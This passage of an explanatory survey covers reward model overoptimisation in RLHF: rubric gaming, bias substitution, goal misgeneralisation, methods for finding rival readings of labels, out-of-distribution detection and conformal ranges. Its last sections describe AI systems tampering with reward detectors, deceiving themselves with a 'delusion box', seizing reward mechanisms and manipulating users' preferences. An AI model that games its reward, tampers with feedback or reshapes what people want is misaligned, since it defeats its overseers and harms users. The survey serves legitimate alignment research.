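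The penalty has had mixed results in practice. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Raychev and colleagues found that a strong penalty can prevent real improvement. The gold rating peaked at 357 with their strongest penalty and at 1,122 with their weakest.

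*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad detector without improving the detector. If the starting policy already flatters users sometimes, training can make flattery much more common without moving the policy very far.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose penalising steepness instead, because they think hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the score a lot. This worked better than the KL penalty in their experiments, including one where a policy had learned to fool a judge of mathematics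 answers. But a detector that overrates all kinds of flattery might be wrong over a broad, flat region, and the method offers no guarantee against that.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement into k rounds, each with a newly trained detector, raises the final gold score by βd × ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4 points. New comparisons would correct errors in unfamiliar cases but would not reduce ordinary noise.

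Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a system that perfectly optimises a fixed and imperfect score for outcomes does far worse than one that acts at random. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, because rearranging the world takes competence. Writing a score good enough to avoid catastrophe would take an impractical amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

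The proof assumes that the policy has an accurate model of its environment and finds the best possible plan, and that nearly all outcomes are close to worthless. It makes Yudkowsky's worry precise, but it doesn't show how close a real system is to those conditions.

### Reusing a detector

When a policy and its detector learn together, the policy's good performance can hide flaws in the detector. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing the finished detector and using it to train a new policy from scratch. Hibbard's 2001 plan depended on a similar step.

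One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In each round, the original policy practised, a program used the true reward to compare clips of its running, and the detector learned from those comparisons. More practice per round made the original policy better but made new policies trained on the finished detector worse. With the most practice, nearly all the clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the detector therefore learned little about bad running, which is how every new policy starts.

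The other experiment had two rooms, and the true reward came from staying in the inner one. The original policies spent little time in the outer room, so the detectors had hardly any data about it and sometimes gave places there very high scores. Some new policies went to those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five detectors fixed this, because the averaged scores for the outer room varied less and had fewer false peaks. Both environments are tiny, and McKinney and colleagues warn that these fixes may not work at larger scale.

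*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports the same kind of test on repaired detectors for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained with these detectors performed almost optimally in all three. But the glucose policy's performance deteriorated when it was trained for much longer than the original repair had taken, so a detector that can train one new policy may still fail under more optimisation.

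### Gaming a rubric

Scoring answers against written criteria doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

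Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any one of them. Dropping about half reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. The improvement is worthwhile for a one-line change, but most of the decline remained.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two reasons for such a decline. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important. They used a panel of three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly satisfied criteria that all three panel members rejected.

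| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

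Using a stronger judge didn't fix the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

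In a sample of these rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance encouraged long answers full of claims. They haven't tested whether changing the weights would solve the problem. Still, it is much easier to list what a friendly answer should contain than every way it could mislead someone.

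### A lawyer who won't answer

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. They scored its answers with a hand-written formula rather than a learned detector. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and it was crude enough that they could see exactly what went wrong. They also tracked a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

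The formula's score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2% because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The responses had grown to the limit of 256 tokens (words or word fragments), and the answer was supposed to come at the end. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of room to give one. Testing it with a higher limit would help tell these apart, but the researchers haven't done so. A penalty for straying, with a strength of 0.02, applied throughout training.

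The true reward changed little, which also hides most of the change in the model's behavior. On the test questions, the original model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40%, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model was right 7.2% of the time and wrong 3.7%, for an average of about 0.04. Near-random guessing and near-silence get almost the same score, though a client would easily notice the difference. A single average can hide a failure even when the reward is based on real answers.

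### Moving a bias instead of removing it

If a detector overrates long answers, subtracting points for length to correct it can shift the policy towards another feature, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the Skywork detectors, with a deduction of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, and repeated each run four times.

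As the penalty increased, average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the share of open-ended trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason confidence rose is that dropping hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" shortens answers. Shorter answers might also leave the model less room to work things out, so the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers.

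Lamparth and colleagues then prove that testing the repaired detector on a fixed set of cases can't reveal this kind of failure. A small invented example shows why. Two policies can each give three kinds of answer, and a repair takes 2 points off the long one:

| Answer | Score before repair | Score after repair | True reward | Policy A at the start | Policy B at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
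| Long and careful | 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Short and careful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 45% | 5% |
| Short and overconfident | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 45% |

With a penalty strength of 1, training policy A on the repaired detector instead of the original raises its average true reward from 1.22 to 1.58. For policy B, the same repair lowers the average from 0.78 to 0.42, and the share of overconfident answers rises from 24% to 66%. The audit distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it is too. Giving the auditors the true reward of every answer wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on which short answers each policy tends to write.

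The actual proof constructs four starting policies for which the same repair has four different results:

- The true reward rises and no other bias changes.
- The true reward rises, but another bias changes as well.
- Another bias changes and the true reward doesn't rise.
- No other bias changes, but the true reward falls because the repair went too far.

Every possible score on the audit distribution is identical in all four cases. That covers accuracy, win rates, calibration and any combination of them.

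The theorem applies to audits whose cases don't come from the starting policy. If testers sampled answers from that policy and knew each answer's true reward, they could in principle reweight the sample to predict the result of training. But training can make a one-in-a-million answer common, and a sample of ordinary size wouldn't contain it.

A second theorem describes testing that is enough to distinguish all four results. The testers train one policy on the original detector and another on the repaired one, then compare the two policies' average true reward and every other unwanted feature. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and reporting any change in the overall scale of the scores, since that changes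 the detector's strength relative to the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. For five, the true reward fell in at least one test, including tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves. For another 12, the papers reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features. For the remaining 13, the papers didn't measure whether the policy improved. Many of these repairs may be fine, but there isn't enough evidence to tell which ones.

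One retested repair had reduced the correlation between length and score across a whole set of answers from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five detectors. But among answers to the same prompt, the four leading detectors favoured shorter ones after the repair, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

The recommended tests can only detect changes in the features that testers measure. If testers track length, confidence and sycophancy, they will miss a bias that shifts to humour.

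### When nobody knows the true reward

The second theorem requires the true reward, which nobody has outside artificial experiments. Researchers substitute a stronger "gold" model for it, but that model is also a learned detector. If the gold model and the detector both overrate flattery, a policy that learns to flatter will raise both scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

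In the story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes on stories written by people. They then used it to rate stories by policies that had trained for hundreds of steps. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line. When a different AI judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it agreed with the gold model in 42 of 80 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The conclusion that less accurate judges train better policies may therefore partly reflect the gold model's biases.

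A decline in the gold score is more informative than a rise. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve by the same amount, so it couldn't make the curve fall while the cheap judge's score rose. They concede that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also checked which criteria the cheap judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. Both checks pointed to template-like shortcuts.

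Using several judges reduces dependence on any one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with each other. But the panel's verdict reversed when the researchers removed the rubric, so they still had to decide which verdict was closer to the intended notion. They chose the verdict reached without it, which is reasonable because the panel also rated the trained model's answers as less accurate.

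They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. It closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but they couldn't use it to detect that the rubric left something out, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric.

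## Handling ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A system could avoid much of this damage if it recognised the cases its detector was likely to misjudge, and then held back or asked somebody. To do this, it would have to find the different rules that fit all the training labels but disagree about new cases. It would also have to notice when an input lies outside the training data altogether.

Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases need different methods because a case can be one without being the other. Praise for a flawed business plan consists of ordinary sentences, but honest and flattering responses to such a plan would differ. A clear, honest answer in French is unfamiliar to a detector trained on English, but anyone who reads French can judge it easily.

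### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

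In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. It can be worse than ordinary incompetence because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

The reward in this experiment was always correct, so the fault was in the policy. But a reward detector can face the same ambiguity. If someone had trained one on pictures of success and failure from those levels, both "touches the coin" and "reaches the right-hand wall" would have fit every label.

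Inductive bias determines which interpretation of the reward a network learns. In another experiment, the reward in a maze was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

A little variety in training can make goal misgeneralisation much rarer, as happened when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in a maze, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the reward had appeared over quite a large area.

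*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why varied training environments matter. If the misleading correlation is the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right feature. If it varies, the amount of data needed in one of the settings studied is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the correlation differs between environments. Doubling γ therefore cuts the data needed to a quarter. A few varied environments can be more useful than many similar ones, but designers still have to know what to vary.

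### HappyFaces

In 2022 Aligned AI, the company where Stuart Armstrong worked, released a benchmark for methods that look for the rival readings themselves. Each image in HappyFaces shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the face:

| Image | In the labelled data? | Verdict from the word | Verdict from the expression |
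|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPY on a smiling face | Yes | Happy | Happy |
| SAD on an unsmiling face | Yes | Sad | Sad |
| HAPPY on an unsmiling face | No | Happy | Sad |
| SAD on a smiling face | No | Sad | Happy |

An ordinary network would probably learn the word because it is more prominent. That would be a serious error in a detector of human emotion but right in a program for reading text, and the labels don't show which the designers want. The benchmark therefore requires both classifiers. A method may use a second set of images that contains all four kinds, but without labels or any hint of which kind each image is. Once the method has produced both classifiers, a person can choose between them by answering one question.

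When the expression in an image conflicts with the word written on it, a person's answer about that image is more informative than an ordinary label. If the person says that an unsmiling face marked HAPPY is sad, that also settles how to classify every other conflicting image.

One method that Aligned AI tested on the benchmark was DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had designed for this kind of problem. It works in three steps:

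1. A network has several output layers, called *heads*, on a shared base. Every head trains to match the labels.
2. On the unlabelled images, training also pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions, so that one head's verdict carries no information about another's.
3. A person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that got the most of them right.

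Rewarding disagreement alone in the second step could fail, because a head could use the same feature as another and give the opposite prediction on every unlabelled image.

DivDis worked well on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, after the researchers had removed every training picture in which the bird and the background conflicted. With two heads and 16 labels, it scored 82.4% on the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. In another test with the same kind of perfect correlation, one label was enough to pick the right head. DivDis did worse on a set of celebrity faces, with 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group.

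### What the scores mean

The difficulty of HappyFaces depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the face conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, the word predicts the expression 90% of the time. A correct word classifier and a correct expression classifier are then far from independent, so DivDis's second step penalises the right answer. DivDis works best at around 50%, where the word does not predict the expression.

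Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. A method can get 0.75 almost at random, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. For example, if both classifiers read the word, one will always be right and the other will be right half the time on the evenly mixed test images, which averages 0.75. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect 1.

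A commenter on the announcement objected that the task looked more like clustering than a test of unfamiliar situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled images to identify the two in which word and face agree. It could then assign the other two groups in both possible ways, which would produce the two classifiers. (The commenter didn't expect this recipe to win, since the sorting step ignores the labels.)

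The objection is right about what HappyFaces tests. A method can study many conflicting images before classifying any, while a detector in use may have to score the first such case anyone has seen. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. No collection of older cases, labelled or not, would have included a patient whose heart had stopped and who was alive and active the next day. Aligned AI said its eventual aim was a method that needs only one image, or even a predicted one.

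The labelled data may also support far more than two readings. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images in which a zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would classify the images just as well. The unlabelled data determines which features are worth separating, because it shows which of them can occur without the others.

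A long list of readings is manageable, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one reading from about 1,000. Getting the intended reading onto the list is harder, but Armstrong is hopeful about it. If an AI's reward comes from videos of happy people, the reading that fits best is "videos like these", but he expects "actual happy people" to come soon after, since it fits the data far more naturally than, say, stock prices would. He believes this strongly but says he hasn't proved it. If he is right, a list of readings for Hibbard's detector would include smiling people as well as smile shapes, and somebody could choose between them.

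### Progress since 2022

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the readings to be independent. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled HappyFaces images and the lower bound is 10%. ACE finds the 50 images on which the first head leans most towards "happy" and the second towards "sad", and the 50 that most clearly show the reverse. It then trains the heads to disagree more strongly on only those 100.

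Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 10%, and ACE with a minimum of 50% beat them when it was 50% or higher. On the original version of Waterbirds, using a minimum of 10% instead of 50% lowered accuracy on the hardest group from 70.9% to 53.9%. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the mix rate from unlabelled data, but they tuned it using the true answers. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant. HappyFaces isn't among the six datasets, so these results don't show how much scores on it have improved.

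Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, had already applied ACE to the coin game. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward there. ACE then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 levels:

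| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Trained on the candidate a person would choose | 71.7% |

One choice between two pictures therefore made a clear difference. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper presents the challenge as solved. The researchers didn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so the results don't show how much of this shortfall came from the learned reward and how much from poor play.

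These tests involve pictures and a simple game, but *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tests a related idea on reward models for text. Its method, HyRe, gives a reward model 100 heads that all train on the same comparisons. Someone then labels a few comparisons of the kind that matters, and each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−number of mistakes on these), so a head with one mistake counts about 20 times as much as a head with four.

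With ten labelled examples for each kind of question, HyRe raised a small reward model's score on the original RewardBench from 88.4% to 89.7%, and a larger one's from 94.0% to 95.0%. With only one example each, the small model scored 86.5%, slightly worse than before. The best possible weights for the heads, chosen using the test answers, would have given 93.1% and 97.2%, so ten examples weren't enough for HyRe to find them.

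HyRe can only choose among interpretations that some mixture of its heads already represents, and nothing in its training makes the heads disagree. It did not improve results on four other datasets, including one of wildlife photographs and one of online comments. The researchers suspect that the right rule for those datasets was outside what the heads had learned.

### Inferring the intent

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model's interpretation of a demonstration to apply a robot's learned reward, without changing it, to objects the robot has never handled. A person might show a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. GPT-4o compares the demonstration with other movements the person did not prefer, and infers an intent such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, GPT-4o judges that it serves the same purpose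 as the paintbrush, so the robot scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush. A toothbrush has a similar name and shape but doesn't serve that purpose, so the robot treats it as a distraction.

The researchers tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 new objects, and measured how often the reward picked the movement a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by about 7% on the other two. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by asking GPT-4o without giving it an intent.

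GIFT depends on inferring the right intent, which the person never states. The same demonstration could mean "pack painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that language models usually choose the wrong reading in ambiguous cases like this. GIFT's tasks were easier, because they had simple goals and the model could contrast good demonstrations with bad ones. But GIFT picks one intent even when its inference is uncertain. Showing the person two candidate intents would be a natural addition, and the researchers suggest asking users further questions.

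### Recognising an unfamiliar input

*Out-of-distribution detection* means giving each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and raising an alarm above some threshold. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, a study from the data company Scale AI, provide a baseline for reward models. They took a model trained to compare English summaries and translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

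| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. This is a problem for training, because a policy changes its answers but usually can't change the prompts.

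The researchers also replaced, added or deleted random words. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. A detector may therefore be most misleading about answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. (In heavily garbled summaries, it isn't clear that the original label still holds.)

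To recognise the translated cases, they used an *energy score*:

S = −ln(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the detector's scores for the two answers, and a higher S is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. If the answers score 2.0 and 0.5, S is −2.2. If they score −1.0 and −2.5, S is 0.8, although the two scores are still 1.5 apart.

The energy score only weakly detected a change as obvious as putting both the text and the summaries in another language. It ranked a random translated pair as less familiar than a random English pair 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the other reported measure follows its usual definition, a threshold that accepted 95% of English pairs would also accept 60% of translated ones.

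The energy score can also fail to guard against reward hacking because it treats high scores as a sign of familiarity, so an answer that the detector greatly overrates will look especially safe. Another problem is that S depends on the overall level of a detector's scores, which comparisons don't determine.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) avoids this by using the detector's internal numbers. It measures how far each of the trained policy's answers lies from the starting policy's answers, relative to how much those normally vary, and reports the share that are statistical outliers. At a threshold of 1%, about 1% of answers would count as outliers even if training had changed nothing, so a share of 30% would suggest a large shift.

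However, distance from the starting policy doesn't always mean error, because a policy that has improved may also write answers unlike its old ones. And, as with the penalty for straying, measuring distance won't reveal flattery that the starting policy already used.

### Ensembles and cautious scoring

Another way to identify doubtful cases is to train several detectors and see whether they agree. If five detectors each misjudged 10% of cases independently, all five would misjudge the same case only once in 100,000. But real detectors share training data and inductive biases, so their errors are far from independent.

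In the Waterbirds experiment, two ordinary networks trained separately scored 34.8% on the hardest group. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Both networks had apparently learned to rely on the background. They would have agreed about many of the pictures they got wrong, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

When detectors disagree, a system can score cautiously, for example by using the lowest score. Suppose two detectors give a candid reply 2.0 and 1.8, and a flattering one 3.6 and 0.4. The flattering reply has the higher average (2.0 against 1.9), but the system would rank the candid reply first because its lowest score is higher (1.8 against 0.4). Siththaranjan and colleagues' detector similarly judged responses by the low end of a range.

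Cautious scoring may also penalize an excellent answer of a new kind, because the detectors may disagree about it. In the coin game, the agent that averaged both rewards did worse than the agent that pursued the right one. Cautious scoring also doesn't correct an error that both detectors share. For example, if both gave the flattering reply 3.6, its minimum would still be 3.6.

### Ranges with a guarantee

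*Conformal prediction* uses a detector's past errors to build a range with a stated chance of containing the correct score. Suppose a detector and an expert have both scored 99 answers out of 10, and the 90th smallest gap between their scores is 1.5. If the detector scores a new answer 7, the range is 5.5 to 8.5. As long as the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, which would put the expert's score within the range.

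The 90% guarantee holds for any detector, however bad, because a worse one gets wider ranges. But the 90% is an average over all cases, so if 5% of answers were flattering falsehoods, the range could miss the expert's score for every one of them without breaking the guarantee.

It also fails when the new cases come from a different source. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used one set of summaries to calibrate ranges for another, and most fell short of the promised 90%. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after seeing other models' answers. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The questions hadn't changed, so a check for unfamiliar questions would not have flagged them.

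*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a limit on the damage:

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − ε − 1/(n + 1)

Here δ is the intended error rate, n is the number of calibration cases, and ε is the size of the shift, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With δ = 0.12, ε = 0.10 and n = 999, coverage is at least 77.9% instead of the intended 88%. In the paper's tests, coverage for a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above this lower limit, even on very hard science questions. But if a policy began to write only answers unlike any in the calibration set, ε would be 1 and no coverage would be guaranteed.

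If designers know how the cases have changed, they can reweight the old cases to match the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reweights by prompt similarity and gets better coverage than the standard method on a broad multiple-choice exam. *Range-GRPO* (2026) applies the idea during training, when each update to the policy can make the calibration data less representative.

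Suppose flattering falsehoods make up 1% of 1,000 calibration cases but half of what the policy now writes. To match the policy's current output, each of those 10 cases must count 50 times, so together they carry half the total weight. If the calibration set had no flattering falsehoods, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

### Asking for help

A system can refer doubtful cases to another model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a fast reward model to score the comparisons it was confident about and sent the rest to a slower, stronger language model. This worked significantly better than sending the same number at random. However, the reward model's confident mistakes are not sent to the stronger judge, which may also share some of the reward model's biases.

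*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard rule for referring a case, which is to defer when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Doubt alone is therefore not a good reason to refer a case. Suppose a mistake is a loss of 1, asking adds a loss of 0.05, and the detector has a 30% chance of being wrong, so relying on it has an expected loss of 0.30. If a person would be wrong 10% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system should ask. If the person would be wrong 28% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.33, and the system does better to rely on the detector.

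A useful measure of doubt also has to rise while there is still time to change course, because an agent that asks after it has sent the email or moved the money can't recover much. Sometimes the agent can ask for one missing fact rather than hand over the decision. The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the decision, even if the agent is more uncertain about something else.

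The number of questions people can answer is also a practical limit. If a training run needs a million scores and the system refers 1% of them to people, they have to answer 10,000 questions. DivDis and ACE need far fewer answers, because each one helps to choose a rule instead of a single score.

But a wrong answer then does more harm. On HappyFaces, anyone can see whether a face is smiling. Suppose a system has found that its data fits both an honesty reading and a flattery reading, and it asks someone to choose between two replies to the would-be restaurant owner, one that praises the plan and one that points out the arithmetic error. Someone who checks the figures will probably choose the correction, but someone who doesn't may well choose the praise, and the system will then apply the flattery reading to every later case.

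## When the system can influence what its detector reads

The methods above treat the people a detector observes as fixed. A capable machine could change those people, and then even an error-free detector could reward it for doing harm. By 2008, Hibbard wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

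Hibbard had dismissed a cruder version of the objection in June 2006. Robin Lee Powell wrote on a mailing list that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and just leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise the result as long-term life satisfaction, which includes love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would classify the result the same way. This is a good answer to the case of a machine that floods brains with pleasure, but it doesn't work against one that lowers people's ambitions, because they could still have love, work and conversation, and be satisfied with less of each.

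In the 2012 note, Hibbard credited the point to two researchers. Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of ideal reinforcement learners, had warned in a 2005 book that an advanced AI might earn more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learners may alter their surroundings to increase their reward, whether or not this achieves what people want. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard illustrated the problem with a machine that earns reward by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the reward continues without the help. He still thought the smiley-face objection was mistaken, but called it moot.

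### Misreading, tampering and persuasion

Suppose a home robot earns reward when its detector judges that its lonely owner is satisfied with life. The robot could earn this reward in several unwanted ways:

| Problem | Example | Is the owner satisfied? | Would better recognition help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The detector mistakes the owner's polite smiles for satisfaction | No | Yes |
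| Tampering | The robot plays the detector old footage of a happy evening | No | No, because the footage shows a satisfied person |
| Changing what people want | The robot persuades the owner that friends aren't worth the trouble | Yes | No, because the detector is right |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes interference with the program that calculates the reward from *feedback tampering*, which is interference with the human feedback that trains the program. For example, the robot could overwrite a stored score, or it could press its owner for generous ratings before the next round of training.

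Hibbard's book sets out an argument by Ring and Orseau that an ideal reinforcement learner would choose to deceive itself. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations, including its reward, with anything it likes. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it could earn honestly, where the maximum is 1:

value of using the box ≥ p

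value of not using it ≤ p × r + (1 − p)

If r is 0.8 and p is 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.90 and not using it is worth at most 0.82. Using the box is better whenever p is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.83 when r is 0.8. Exploring can make the agent more certain that the box exists.

Hibbard's solution was to calculate the reward from the machine's model of the world instead of from its observations. He used his dogs as an example: he couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cared about the dogs themselves rather than about seeing happy dogs. A robot built this way would gain nothing from old footage, because its model would represent the footage as old. But its detector would have to locate the owner, and the owner's state of mind, inside a model the robot had learned for itself, which may well be harder than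 reading a face.

Ring and Orseau's argument also assumes an agent that plans to maximise its future reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but it doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. A policy that became helpful because helpfulness earned reward might have no interest in the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that such an interest appears later. A trainer can teach a bear cub to behave well by giving it fish, but the adult grizzly may realise it is strong enough to take the fish. Similarly, an AI that never had a chance to tamper during training might later reinterpret its past rewards as coming from a mechanism it could seize. The analogy shows how good behaviour in training could mislead people, but not how often AI systems would reinterpret their rewards this way.

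A system can also change what people want without breaking into anything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first one earns −100 points. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. If the assistant shows him conspiracy theories at all ten steps, it collects 800 points, but the total would be −1,000 under Bob's original preferences.

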